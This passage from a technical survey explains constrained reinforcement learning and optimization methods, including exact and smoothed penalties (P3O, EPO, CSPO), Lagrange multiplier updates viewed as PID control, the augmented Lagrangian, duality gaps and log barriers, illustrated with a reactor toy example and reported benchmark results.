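As $x$ increases, the cosine falls and the sine rises, so the solution is the largest permitted value, $x^* = \arcsin\varepsilon$, with multiplier $\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$. The weighted sum $\cos x + c\sin x$ is concave on this interval for every $c \ge 0$, so its minimum is at an endpoint rather than at $x^*$, even when $c$ equals the multiplier. For $c < 1$ the minimum is at $\pi/2$, which breaks the limit. For $c > 1$ it is at 0, where the objective is at its worst. At $c = 1$ the two endpoints tie.

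An exact penalty does solve the problem. Take $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so that the solution is at 30° with a cosine of 0.866, and minimize

$$\cos x + \rho\,\max(0,\, \sin x - 0.5).$$

Below 30° the penalty is zero and the cosine is falling, so the total falls as $x$ rises to the limit. Just above 30° the slope is $-\sin x + \rho\cos x$, which is positive if $\rho$ exceeds the multiplier, about 0.58. Above that weight, 30° is a local minimum. The total is 0.866 at 30° and $0.5\rho$ at 90°, so at $\rho = 1$ the total is lower at 90°, where it is 0.5. The solution at 30° becomes the global minimum only when $\rho$ exceeds 1.73. For other values of $\varepsilon$, the global threshold is $\sqrt{(1+\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)}$.

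The gap between 0.58 and 1.73 exists because $x^*$ does not minimize the Lagrangian here, so the third inequality in the proof fails. Even a weight above 1.73 does not guarantee that a gradient method finds the solution. The slope at 90°, the upper end of the range, is $-1$ for every weight, so 90° is always a local minimum. With a weight of 2, a search that starts above 63° ends at 90°, and raising the weight to 10 moves that threshold to 84°.

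A CMDP allows randomized policies. One that chooses 0° and 90° with equal probability meets the budget of 0.5 on the average sine and has an average cosine of 0.5, much better than the 0.866 of the best single angle. An exact penalty on the average sine selects this mixture at any weight above 1. A weighted sum with $c = 1$ gives every mixture of the two ends the same score, and any other coefficient selects one end. The same tie occurs for the policy in the first section that overheats one batch in ten. Altman showed that the best policy may have to randomize, and when it does, a fixed coefficient cannot make it the only optimum.

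Ramirez and colleagues have two further objections to weighted sums. First, tuning the coefficient can take repeated training runs. When they replicated an earlier experiment that required a network to use at most half of its parameters, they needed seven runs to find a coefficient that met the target to within one percentage point. Second, weighted sums make it harder to hold developers accountable. A developer who lowers a coefficient relaxes the requirement, but the change looks like routine tuning, and there is no stated limit to check the result against.

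These arguments do not apply to exact penalties, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical methods that penalize the violation instead of the constraint function. An exact penalty can reach solutions that weighted sums miss. Its weight only has to exceed a threshold, so a developer can keep doubling it until the violation disappears. The limit also remains in the formula, so anyone can check the trained system against it. The accountability objection still applies, but only when someone lowers the weight below the threshold and reports the limit but not the weight.

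### Exact penalties in reinforcement learning

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RL algorithm, collects a batch of episodes with the current policy, then uses that batch to improve the policy while discouraging large changes in action probabilities. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) adds an exact penalty to PPO and calls the result P3O. The penalty is $\kappa$ times the sum, over the constraints, of any amount by which the estimated expected cost exceeds its budget.

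Zhang and colleagues use the same chain of inequalities as above to prove that P3O's penalty is exact. They derive the third inequality from the KKT conditions, a step that is valid for convex problems but not in general for optimizing the weights of a neural network. The proof can be repaired if strong duality holds, meaning that the minimum of the Lagrangian at the right multipliers equals the optimal value of the constrained problem. Strong duality holds for a finite CMDP with a feasible policy when every randomized policy is available, because the problem is then linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. A flexible network comes close to making every such policy available, but a small or badly trained one may not.

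Zhang and colleagues compared P3O with three other methods. CPO solves an approximate constrained problem at each update, FOCOPS finds an improved policy without regard to the network and then fits the network to it, and PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a multiplier during training. In the first task a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay in a narrower safe region. In the second a moving point collects apples and avoids bombs. The results are averages over five runs:

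| Method | Circle: reward | Circle: cost (limit 50) | Gather: reward | Gather: cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 | 46.2 | 4.57 | 0.51 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 | 34.5 | 3.14 | 0.51 |
| CPO | 214.5 | 57.7 | 3.11 | 0.73 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.8 | 27.7 | 3.49 | 0.48 |

P3O earned the most reward on both tasks, partly because it used nearly the whole cost budget, while FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian left 15 to 22 units unused on the first task. On the second task, P3O's average cost was slightly over the limit.

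The multiplier that sets the threshold is unknown in advance and depends on the scales of reward and cost. Zhang and colleagues put their estimates of how good and how costly each action is on a common scale, so a fixed weight of 20 worked across their tasks. They also offer a version that raises the weight step by step up to a maximum.

The weight needs a maximum because P3O evaluates a new policy on data from the old one. For $m$ constraints, Zhang and colleagues bound the resulting error by a quantity of order $\kappa m\sqrt{\delta}$, where $\delta$ measures how far the policy has moved. Keeping the same bound with a weight ten times as large requires a $\delta$ a hundred times smaller. The penalty's kink at the limit can also make updates overshoot. With a weight of 20 and a gradient step size of 0.01, the slope just over the reactor's limit is about 18, so one update cools the reactor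 by nearly two degrees, and the reward then takes about nine updates to bring it back to the limit.

### Noise and the order of averaging

An RL algorithm has only a noisy estimate of a policy's expected cost. If a policy is exactly at its cost limit, about half of the batches will overestimate its cost and incur a penalty, while the other half will underestimate it and get no offsetting reward. If the errors are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average penalty is about $0.4\rho\sigma$, although the true violation is zero. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a rectified quantity is at least as large as the rectified average.

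Such noise can remove the main advantage of an exact penalty. Suppose each batch estimates the reactor's excess, $x - 2$, with a standard deviation of 0.5, or five degrees. The average slope of the penalized loss is then

$$2(x-3) + \rho\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-2}{0.5}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, here the probability that the estimate shows a violation. At the limit $\Phi$ is one half, so the reactor settles there only if $\rho = 4$. With a weight of 2 it settles almost three degrees too hot, and with 20 about five degrees too cold. As with the weighted sum, only one weight is right. Larger batches bring back much of the exactness. If the standard deviation is one degree, a weight of 20 leaves the reactor about one degree below its limit.

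When episodes really differ in cost, the order of averaging and rectifying determines what the algorithm penalizes. If it averages the costs first, it penalizes a policy only for exceeding the CMDP's average budget. If it rectifies each episode's cost first, it penalizes every episode that goes over. Policy B from the previous section, with one batch in 100 at a cost of 800, met its average budget of 10, so averaging first gives it no penalty. Rectifying each batch first gives it an average excess of 7.9, while policy A, with a cost of 9 in every batch, has none. A designer who worries about rare disasters may well prefer to rectify first.

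*SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a driving benchmark, used an exact penalty of this kind. Its algorithm estimates the future cost from each state, averages the excess over the budget, counting states within the budget as zero, and multiplies the average by a fixed weight of 5. On a task where the car had to keep below 1.5 metres per second, it had the highest reward of five methods, 685, and the lowest cost, 5.4 per episode. In a traffic simulator, it reached the destination in 73% of episodes at a cost of 4.3. A method that learns a separate multiplier for each state had a lower cost, 3.3, but reached the destination in 68% of episodes. The cost could stay high if the weight was too small, but once the weight was large enough, raising it further hardly changed the learning curves, as the theorem predicts.

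### Smoothing and rescaling the penalty

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, object to P3O's penalty for two reasons. Its slope is constant, which they consider too weak to bring back a policy far outside the limit, and its kink lies exactly where the best policy often is. Their algorithm, EPO, charges for the violation $v$ by

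$$\frac{1}{\mu}\left(\alpha v + (1-\alpha)v^2\right),$$

with $\alpha = 1$ near the limit, 0.5 further out and 0 far outside. Close to the limit this is an exact penalty, and Gao and colleagues prove that it gives the constrained solution if $1/\mu$ exceeds the largest multiplier.

The version they train with, however, replaces $\max(0, g)$ with the smooth function $\log(1+e^g)$, which is positive even inside the limit. They also multiply it by $e^g$, which shrinks inside the limit but does not vanish. For the reactor, with $g = x - 2$, this version settles at the limit only when $1/\mu = 4$. When $1/\mu = 20$, it settles at $x = 1.31$, about seven degrees too cold. Much like noise in the cost estimate, smoothing gives the algorithm a usable slope on both sides of the limit but makes the solution depend on the weight again.

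Gao and colleagues report higher reward and faster recovery than P3O on eight simulated tasks, with three runs each. A later comparison was less favourable. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, tested EPO and ten other methods against their own algorithm, constraint-sensitive policy optimization. CSPO is a hybrid. It adjusts a multiplier during training and adds a quadratic penalty that acts only during violations:

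$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\frac{\max(0, g(\theta))^2}{\lVert\nabla g(\theta_k)\rVert^2},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\theta_k$ for their values at the start of the update. (A small constant keeps the denominator from reaching zero.) Dividing by the squared gradient makes the correction proportional to the estimated distance to the limit, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of that distance to cover. The correction also no longer depends on the units of the cost. With an ordinary quadratic penalty, measuring the reactor's excess in degrees instead of tens of degrees would make the penalty a hundred times larger.

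With the quadratic term alone and $\alpha = 0.3$, the value Belouadah and colleagues used for navigation tasks, the reactor would exceed its limit by 0.87. Once the multiplier reaches 2, the reactor settles at the limit and the quadratic term is zero. Belouadah and colleagues prove that adding the quadratic term does not change the KKT solutions.

They ran nine tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five runs per method. Six of the tasks show the range of results for CSPO and EPO:

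| Task | CSPO: return | CSPO: cost | EPO: return | EPO: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 | 24.5 | 2,755 | 13.9 |
| Humanoid | 6,497 | 18.0 | 5,746 | 13.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 | 15.5 | 2,102 | 10.9 |
| Hopper | 1,692 | 7.1 | 1,340 | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 | 23.7 | 20.2 | 24.6 |
| PointButton | 10.2 | 24.4 | 6.4 | 24.3 |

EPO left about half its budget unused on the first four tasks, in which simulated robots run under a speed limit. A smoothed penalty that still applies inside the limit would produce this pattern, although CSPO also left much of its budget unused on two of those tasks. On Hopper, P3O had a return of 1,255 at a cost of 24.4. CSPO was not always the best, as FOCOPS had a return of 2,871 on HalfCheetah while staying within the budget. Belouadah and colleagues warn that their scaling depends on accurate cost gradients, which are hard to get when costs are rare.

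*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) studies policies that should visit as many different situations as possible while respecting a constraint. If strong duality holds, its quadratic penalty needs a weight of order $1/\varepsilon$ to bring both the expected violation and the shortfall in the objective below $\varepsilon$. The reactor needs a weight of the same order to bring its overshoot below $\varepsilon$, because that overshoot is $2/(2+\rho)$.

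A quadratic penalty needs many episodes when its gradient is estimated from samples. That gradient is the violation times the violation's gradient, and Wolf and colleagues estimate both factors from the same batch, so the errors are correlated and the product of the estimates is biased. Keeping the bias small takes batches of order $1/\varepsilon^4$ episodes, and with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates the total is of order $1/\varepsilon^6$. Halving $\varepsilon$ would therefore take 64 times as many episodes, though Wolf and colleagues expect the true requirement to be lower. In return, the guarantee covers the final policy, whereas earlier guarantees for this problem covered only an average over training.

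In the grid-world test, 97% of the policies from the last 1,000 rounds of training kept the violation below 0.1, compared with 65% for a tuned method that adjusts a multiplier. An excessive weight mainly slowed training, which took about 5,000 rounds with a weight of 1 and 10,000 with a weight of 100. The final policies were nearly the same.

### The penalty theorem of Certifiable Safe RLHF

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, apply the exact penalty to language models. They maximize

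$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\max(0,\, J_C(\pi) - d),$$

where $J_R$ is the average helpfulness reward, $J_C$ the average harm score from a cost model and $d$ the budget. Here $\lambda$ is a fixed weight and not a multiplier. According to their theorem, if every reward lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, a weight of at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ keeps the violation below $\varepsilon$ and gives at least as much reward as the constrained optimum.

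To derive such a bound, let $\hat\pi$ maximize the penalized objective, let $\pi^*$ be the constrained optimum and let $v$ be the violation of $\hat\pi$. Since $\pi^*$ incurs no penalty and $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well,

$$J_R(\hat\pi) - \lambda v \ge J_R(\pi^*), \qquad\text{so}\qquad v \le \frac{J_R(\hat\pi) - J_R(\pi^*)}{\lambda} \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{\lambda}.$$

The last step holds because two averages that both lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ differ by at most $2R_{\max}$. The violation is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ if $\lambda \ge 2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, twice the weight in the theorem. The published proof gets the smaller constant by assuming that the constrained optimum has a reward of at least zero, which the theorem's conditions do not guarantee.

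The theorem as published is correct if rewards are never negative. For rewards of either sign, $R_{\max}$ should be replaced by the range between the lowest and highest reward. Suppose $R_{\max} = 1$ and a model can give two answers. The first has a reward of $-1$ and sits exactly on the budget, while the second has a reward of 1 and exceeds the budget by $1.5\varepsilon$. At the theorem's weight of $1/\varepsilon$, the first scores $-1$ and the second scores $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, so the model learns to give the second answer, and the violation is larger than $\varepsilon$. The range of rewards is 2, which gives a weight of $2/\varepsilon$. At that weight the second answer scores $1 - 3 = -2$, so the model learns to give the first.

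The corrected bound requires neither convexity nor multipliers, so it covers any class of policies, but it holds only for a global maximum of the penalized objective. It is also much weaker than the exact-penalty theorem, because it permits a violation at every finite weight and the weight has to grow as $1/\varepsilon$. The extra reward in the theorem is not a pure gain either, since the derivation shows that $\hat\pi$ can get more reward than $\pi^*$ only where staying within the budget limited the reward of $\pi^*$.

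Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate weight by experiment rather than from the bound. If rewards ran from $-5$ to 5, a weight of 30, one of the values they tried, would guarantee only that the average harm score exceeds its budget by no more than 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who needs the average to stay within $d$ could set the budget in the penalty to $d - \varepsilon$, if some policy can meet that budget, and use the weight that the bound gives for a violation of at most $\varepsilon$.

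## Adjusting the weight during training with Lagrange multipliers

Someone has to choose the weight of every penalty in the previous section. The most common method in constrained RL finds it during training instead. It uses the weighted sum, whose coefficient ought to equal the Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm raises that coefficient while the cost is over budget and lowers it when there is room to spare. For a single limit, the update is

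$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\, g(x_k)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $x_k$ minimizes $f(x) + \lambda_k g(x)$, or at least moves towards the minimum.

For the reactor, the minimizer is $x = 3 - \lambda/2$, so the violation is $1 - \lambda/2$. Starting from $\lambda = 0$ and re-optimizing $x$ each time gives:

| Step size $\eta$ | Temperature $x$ in successive rounds | Behaviour |
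|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2.5, 2.25, 2.125 | settles smoothly, outside the limit throughout |
| 2 | 3, 2, 2, 2 | reaches the limit in one update |
| 3 | 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 | swings across the limit, less each time |
| 4 | 3, 1, 3, 1 | never settles |
| 5 | 3, 0.5, 3, 0.5 | never settles |

Each update multiplies the distance between $\lambda$ and its correct value, 2, by $1 - \eta/2$. If the step size $\eta$ is above 4, $\lambda$ swings around 2 by growing amounts and would diverge if the rule did not stop it at zero.

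This method is called dual ascent. The dual function gives the lowest value of the weighted sum for each $\lambda$. For the reactor it is $\lambda - \lambda^2/4$, which peaks at $\lambda = 2$ with a value of 1, the same as the loss at the constrained solution. Its slope, $1 - \lambda/2$, equals the violation, so each update moves $\lambda$ in the direction that increases the dual function.

### A fast policy and a slow multiplier

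Training a new RL policy for every value of $\lambda$ would take too much computation. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO), Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) instead updated the policy and $\lambda$ together, with much larger steps for the policy, so that $\lambda$ stays nearly constant while the policy adapts to it. RCPO trains the policy on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, and updates $\lambda$ from the measured constraint. They proved that the algorithm converges to a policy that satisfies the constraint, provided that every local minimum of the cost also satisfies it. They did not prove that this policy has the highest reward.

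The RCPO experiments used six simulated robots, with average torque limited to 25%. RCPO finished slightly above the limit on three, at 25.2%, 26% and 26.7%. Fixed penalty coefficients transferred badly between robots. A coefficient of 0.1 cut the torque of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, to 13.9%, but the robot earned no reward, whereas RCPO earned 1,547 at 26.7%. On Humanoid, the same coefficient left torque at 28.5%, above the limit. RCPO did badly on Walker2d, where it earned a reward of 592 and ended just over the limit, while training with no penalty met the limit and earned 3,364.

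### The update as a controller

While $\lambda$ stays above zero, the update adds up past violations:

$$\lambda_k = \lambda_0 + \eta \sum_{j<k} g(x_j).$$

A process engineer would recognize this update as integral control, in which the correction is proportional to the accumulated error. It is the "I" in PID (proportional–integral–derivative) control, one of the most widely used control techniques. *Experimental Validation of Feedback Optimization in Power Distribution Grids* (2019) applies the same update to real equipment. The controller measures how far the grid exceeds its limits, instead of computing this from a model, and adds the result to the multipliers.

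The sum also shows why violations are hard to avoid with this method. Starting from zero, the reactor's multiplier can reach 2 only after the violations, minus any slack, add up to $2/\eta$. With a step size of 1, the violations are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2. If the multiplier started at $\lambda = 3$, the temperature would instead approach the limit from below, at 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, but choosing a starting value above the multiplier's final value requires a rough idea of that final value.

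Oscillation is the other weakness of integral control. If the policy responds slowly, the multiplier keeps rising until the violation ends, and by then it is too high. Suppose the reactor's temperature follows the gradient of the weighted sum continuously while the multiplier accumulates the violation at a rate $\alpha$:

$$\dot x = -2(x-3) - \lambda, \qquad \dot\lambda = \alpha(x-2).$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

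$$\ddot x + 2\dot x + \alpha(x-2) = 0,$$

the equation of a weight on a spring, with friction 2 and stiffness $\alpha$. It oscillates if $\alpha$ exceeds 1. With $\alpha = 4$, a reactor that starts at $x = 3$ cools to 1.84, more than a degree and a half below the limit, before it comes back.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) adds a proportional term to the multiplier, equal to $\beta$ times the current violation. In the reactor this raises the friction from 2 to $2 + \beta$, and with $\alpha = 4$, setting $\beta = 2$ removes the overshoot. The paper also adds a derivative term, which raises the multiplier when the cost is climbing, even while the cost is still below the limit.

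The integral term is still necessary because, with only a proportional term, the multiplier would be $\beta\max(0, x-2)$. This amounts to the quadratic penalty with weight $\beta$ and leaves the same permanent violation.

A proportional term helps only if the policy moves gradually. If $x$ is fully re-optimized after each update, as in the table, the term has no lag to correct. At a step size of 3, where the swings would otherwise die out, adding a proportional term with coefficient 1 makes them grow.

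Stooke and colleagues tested their controller with PPO in Safety Gym, where simulated robots have to reach goals without touching hazards. Integral control alone produced oscillations or slow recovery from overshoot in most environments. Adding the proportional term damped the oscillations, and in the four environments studied in detail it reduced total violation over a wide range of integral step sizes. A very large integral step also removed the oscillations, contrary to what the spring equation suggests, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Adding the derivative term stopped the cost from overshooting its limit.

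The right controller settings depend on the scale of the rewards. If all rewards are ten times larger, the correct multiplier is also ten times larger, so the same settings have only a tenth of the effect. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Training curves then stayed nearly the same when the reward scale changed by a factor of 100.

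Later work treats the controller as a separate design choice. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) treats the training step as a black box and assumes only that a higher multiplier leads to a smaller violation. *SPPID* (2026) extends PID control of multipliers to a general framework for constrained optimization.

### The augmented Lagrangian method

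Nonlinear programming has had a remedy for the same oscillations since 1969. The augmented Lagrangian combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty of weight $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_c(x,\lambda) = f(x) + \frac{1}{2c}\Big[\max\big(0,\, \lambda + c\,g(x)\big)^2 - \lambda^2\Big].$$

Near an active limit, $\mathcal{L}_c$ equals $f + \lambda g + \tfrac{c}{2}g^2$. The classic algorithm, the method of multipliers, minimizes $\mathcal{L}_c$ over $x$, replaces $\lambda$ with $\max(0, \lambda + c\,g(x))$, and repeats both steps.

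For the reactor with $c = 20$, successive minimizations give temperatures of 2.09, 2.008 and 2.0008. The second is within a tenth of a degree of the limit, while the quadratic penalty alone needed a weight of 198 to get that close. Each round multiplies the error in $\lambda$ by $2/(2+c)$, so the temperatures don't oscillate for any value of $c$, whereas plain dual ascent fails to converge at any step size of 4 or more.

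The quadratic term can also create a local minimum at the constrained solution. In the cosine problem from the previous section, no weighted sum has its minimum there. With a limit of 0.5 on the sine, the augmented Lagrangian has a local minimum there once $c$ exceeds about 1.54.

Solvers minimize $\mathcal{L}_c$ only to within a tolerance and raise $c$ when the violation has not shrunk enough since the last round. A very large $c$ makes $\mathcal{L}_c$ much steeper across the limit than along it, which slows gradient methods. For a neural network, even approximate minimization takes too much computation, so developers take one or a few gradient steps instead.

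That shortcut turns out to be PI control, meaning PID without the derivative term. For an equality constraint $h(x) = 0$, the gradient of the augmented Lagrangian is

$$\nabla f(x) + \big(\lambda + c\,h(x)\big)\nabla h(x).$$

In the bracket, $\lambda$ is the integral term, proportional to the sum of past violations, and $c\,h(x)$ is the proportional term, based on the current violation. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that for equality constraints, PI control and the augmented Lagrangian method produce identical sequences of $x$ if the proportional coefficient equals $c$ and the starting multipliers match. With inequality constraints the sequences can differ, because the methods apply the floor at zero in different places, but both are locally stable at the same solutions. PI control can therefore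 converge to any well-behaved local solution from nearby, given a large enough coefficient and small enough steps, a guarantee that plain dual ascent lacks. On the cosine problem, Ramirez and colleagues found that PI updates reached the solution at every limit they tried, while plain updates circled it or stopped at an endpoint.

The equivalence requires exactly one gradient step per multiplier update. From the second step on, the PI version follows the gradient of the ordinary weighted sum with a fixed coefficient, and Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in that case. PPO takes many gradient steps on each batch, so the theorem does not strictly cover the Safety Gym experiments. CSPO, the hybrid from the previous section, is closer to the explicit method. Its quadratic term stays in the policy's objective, so the correction changes at every gradient step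 even though the multiplier stays fixed until the next batch. Belouadah and colleagues designed it this way to make up for what they call "dual lag".

### What duality guarantees

The dual function never exceeds the best loss that satisfies the constraints. The difference between its maximum and that loss is called the duality gap. If the gap is not zero, no multiplier makes the weighted sum equivalent to the constrained problem. The reactor problem has no gap. In the cosine problem with a limit of 0.5, the dual function has a maximum of 0.5 and the best single angle gives a loss of 0.866, so the gap is 0.366. Randomizing between 0° and 90°, as in the previous section, closes the gap.

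CMDPs allow randomization, and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that CMDPs have no gap even with continuous states and actions. The proof requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that meets every constraint with room to spare. As in the finite case, reward and cost are linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, and for any two policies there is a third whose frequencies are the average of theirs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, which rules out a gap.

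Paternain and colleagues bound the loss in optimality by a constant times $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ for a network that can match any policy to within an error $\varepsilon$. A discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 multiplies the error by 100. They also note that most policy networks output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. Such a network could not represent the reactor policy that runs one batch in ten at $x = 3$ and the rest at $x = 2$, because a bell curve has only one peak.

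The convergence proof also assumes that the RL algorithm solves each weighted problem almost optimally. In a small grid world where an agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability, the gap effectively vanished when each problem was solved exactly, and shrank more slowly with a single gradient step per update.

The gap can return if the constraint has to hold for a range of possible dynamics. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere between two values. The gap is positive in this example, but disappears if the two values are equal.

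### When the last policy is the wrong one

Even with no gap, the correct multiplier may not identify the correct policy. In the reactor example, each overheated batch has a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.1. Running at $x = 3$ instead of 2 overheats the batch but lowers the loss by 1. The best response is therefore to overheat every batch if $\lambda$ is below 1 and none if it is above 1. At exactly 1, overheating every batch, overheating none, and any mixture of the two are equally good.

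Dual ascent never settles on a single policy here. Each overheated round raises $\lambda$ by $0.9\eta$ and each safe round lowers it by $0.1\eta$, so in the long run one round in ten overheats. That average meets the constraint exactly, but if a developer stops training and keeps the last policy, the reactor will either always overheat or never overheat.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem with a monitoring task. An agent moves between a central area and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. The solution is to pick each permitted move with probability one half. Maximising the weighted rewards instead means visiting the centre as often as possible or staying in one region forever, except when both multipliers equal 1 and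 every policy scores the same. During training, the agent switched between these policies and met the requirements only on average.

One solution is to store every policy from training and pick one at random for each run, but this is impractical for large networks. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead train a policy that takes the multiplier as an input, and they keep updating the multiplier after deployment so that it records how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement. They proved that the long-run averages satisfy the constraints with probability one, and that the gap between the reward and the optimum is at most proportional to $\eta$. In a test with four regions, all 100 runs met the requirements.

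This solution suits a requirement about averages, such as average time spent monitoring. It doesn't help when each violation does damage, because the agent still alternates between policies that violate the constraint and policies that overcorrect. If the weighted problem has a unique best policy at the correct multiplier, the agent's policies approach that policy, and the last one is safe to keep once the multiplier has settled.

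### How hard the step size is to tune

With a multiplier, a developer has to choose a step size instead of a coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues tested which is easier to choose well. They trained a linear classifier on 400 points and required its average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, as fixed coefficients and as step sizes.

| | Fixed coefficient | Multiplier step size |
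|---|---|---|
| Values within one point of 70% | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Values that left the probability too low | 14, all at 54% or less | 5, all at 60% or less |
| Values that pushed it too high | 6, all at 75% or more | none |
| Accuracy of the closest feasible result | 74% | 84% |

Only the five smallest step sizes, including zero, failed, because the multiplier had not grown enough by the end of training. In almost all the successful runs, the multiplier settled at 1.83.

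The result depends partly on the grid of coefficients tested, which jumps from 1 to 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search may well find a coefficient in between that works, and 1.83 is worth trying, given the multiplier's final value. The test therefore shows that the range of usable fixed coefficients is narrow, not that none works, while usable step sizes range from about 0.002 to 100. The test was also easy for the multiplier because the model was small and there was no sampling noise.

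Ramirez and colleagues answer five objections to constrained training. They accept that a penalty is the better choice for a preference with no clear threshold. Another objection is that fixed coefficients are convenient. They reply that the multiplier fits into the same training code and added only 5% and 2% to the running time in two tests. Fixed coefficients may be good enough in many applications, but Ramirez and colleagues argue that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement. A constraint satisfied on training data may fail on new data, but they say this is equally true of penalties.

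The strongest objection to constrained training is that it is hard. Estimates of the constraint are noisy, training can oscillate or diverge, and damping the oscillations adds settings to tune. Ramirez and colleagues reply that a weighted sum is just as noisy and nonconvex, and moves the difficulty into choosing the coefficient. This reply works well against weighted sums but less well against exact penalties, because their weight only has to exceed a threshold.

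However, the multiplier handles noise better than an exact penalty does, because its update counts underestimates of the cost as well as overestimates, so the errors cancel on average. With the noise from the previous section and a step size of 1, the reactor's average temperature is at the limit, with fluctuations of about three degrees. A step size of 0.1 reduces the fluctuations to less than one degree, but the multiplier takes longer to reach its correct value.

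### A multiplier that keeps growing

If no policy can meet the constraint, the violation never reaches zero and the multiplier grows without end. Suppose a fault in the cooling system keeps the reactor at $x = 2.2$ or above. With a step size of 1, $\lambda$ rises by at least 0.2 every round, and the profit counts for less and less in the weighted sum. Ramirez and colleagues recommend watching for a multiplier that keeps growing, because it often means that the constraint is impossible to satisfy.

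The policy may also be stuck in a local optimum, the network may be too small to represent a feasible policy, or a multiplier that started at zero may not have grown large enough yet. The cost curve helps to tell these causes apart. If the cost is still falling, training needs more time. If it has levelled off above the budget while the multiplier climbs, more weight is unlikely to help. RCPO and CSPO both allow for a maximum value of $\lambda$, in which case the warning sign is a multiplier that stays at its maximum.

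A multiplier that has grown too large also causes problems after the constraint becomes feasible again. If the cooling fault lasts 50 rounds, $\lambda$ rises from 2 to 12. After the repair, the reactor runs at its lowest possible temperature, say $x = 0$, for four rounds before it starts to warm up. Control engineers call this windup and prevent it by pausing the integral term while the equipment is at its physical limit.

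## Staying inside the limit with a barrier

A multiplier that starts at zero reaches its correct value only after the violations have added up. A barrier acts before the limit instead: it is an added term that grows without bound as the limit comes near. The usual choice is a logarithm, which turns the reactor problem into

$$\min_{x<2}\; (x-3)^2 - \mu \ln(2-x),$$

where $\mu$ sets the strength of the barrier. Let $s = 2-x$ be the gap to the limit. Setting the derivative to zero gives

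$$2(1+s) = \frac{\mu}{s}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{-1+\sqrt{1+2\mu}}{2}.$$

| $\mu$ | Gap $s$ | $\mu$ divided by the multiplier | Barrier's slope $\mu/s$ | Loss above the constrained optimum | Barrier's curvature $\mu/s^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | 0.5 | 2.73 | 0.866 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.05 | 2.10 | 0.098 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 2.01 | 0.010 | 404 |

The barrier's slope takes the place of the multiplier in the first KKT condition. As $\mu$ shrinks, the slope approaches the true multiplier, 2, and the gap approaches $\mu/2$. In general, the gap is close to $\mu$ divided by the multiplier, so the solution stays closer to a limit when relaxing that limit would improve the objective more. The last KKT condition sets the product of multiplier and gap to zero, but with the barrier this product equals $\mu$. The solutions for shrinking $\mu$ form a curve called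 the central path. With several limits, it runs through the interior of the feasible region and reaches the boundary only at its end.

The last column shows why people don't start with a tiny $\mu$. At $\mu = 0.01$ the barrier has a curvature of about 400, against 2 for the loss itself, so a step that is safe elsewhere is far too long here. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, starting at $x = 1.955$, moves to 1.974, then to 1.990, and on the third step crosses the limit, where the logarithm is undefined.

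### How IPOPT follows the central path

Industrial solvers handle the curvature with Newton's method and lower $\mu$ in stages. A standard example is IPOPT, which Wächter and Biegler (2004) describe in detail in *On the Implementation of an Interior-Point Filter Line-Search Algorithm*. Wächter lists the optimal control of industrial processes among IPOPT's uses and considers it particularly suitable for large problems, with up to millions of variables.

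IPOPT puts barriers only on simple bounds, such as $x_i \ge 0$. It converts every other inequality, $g(x) \le 0$, into an equation with a slack variable, $g(x) + s = 0$, and a bound, $s \ge 0$. For a given $\mu$ it then looks for a point that satisfies

$$\nabla f(x) + \nabla c(x)\lambda - z = 0, \qquad c(x) = 0, \qquad x_i z_i = \mu,$$

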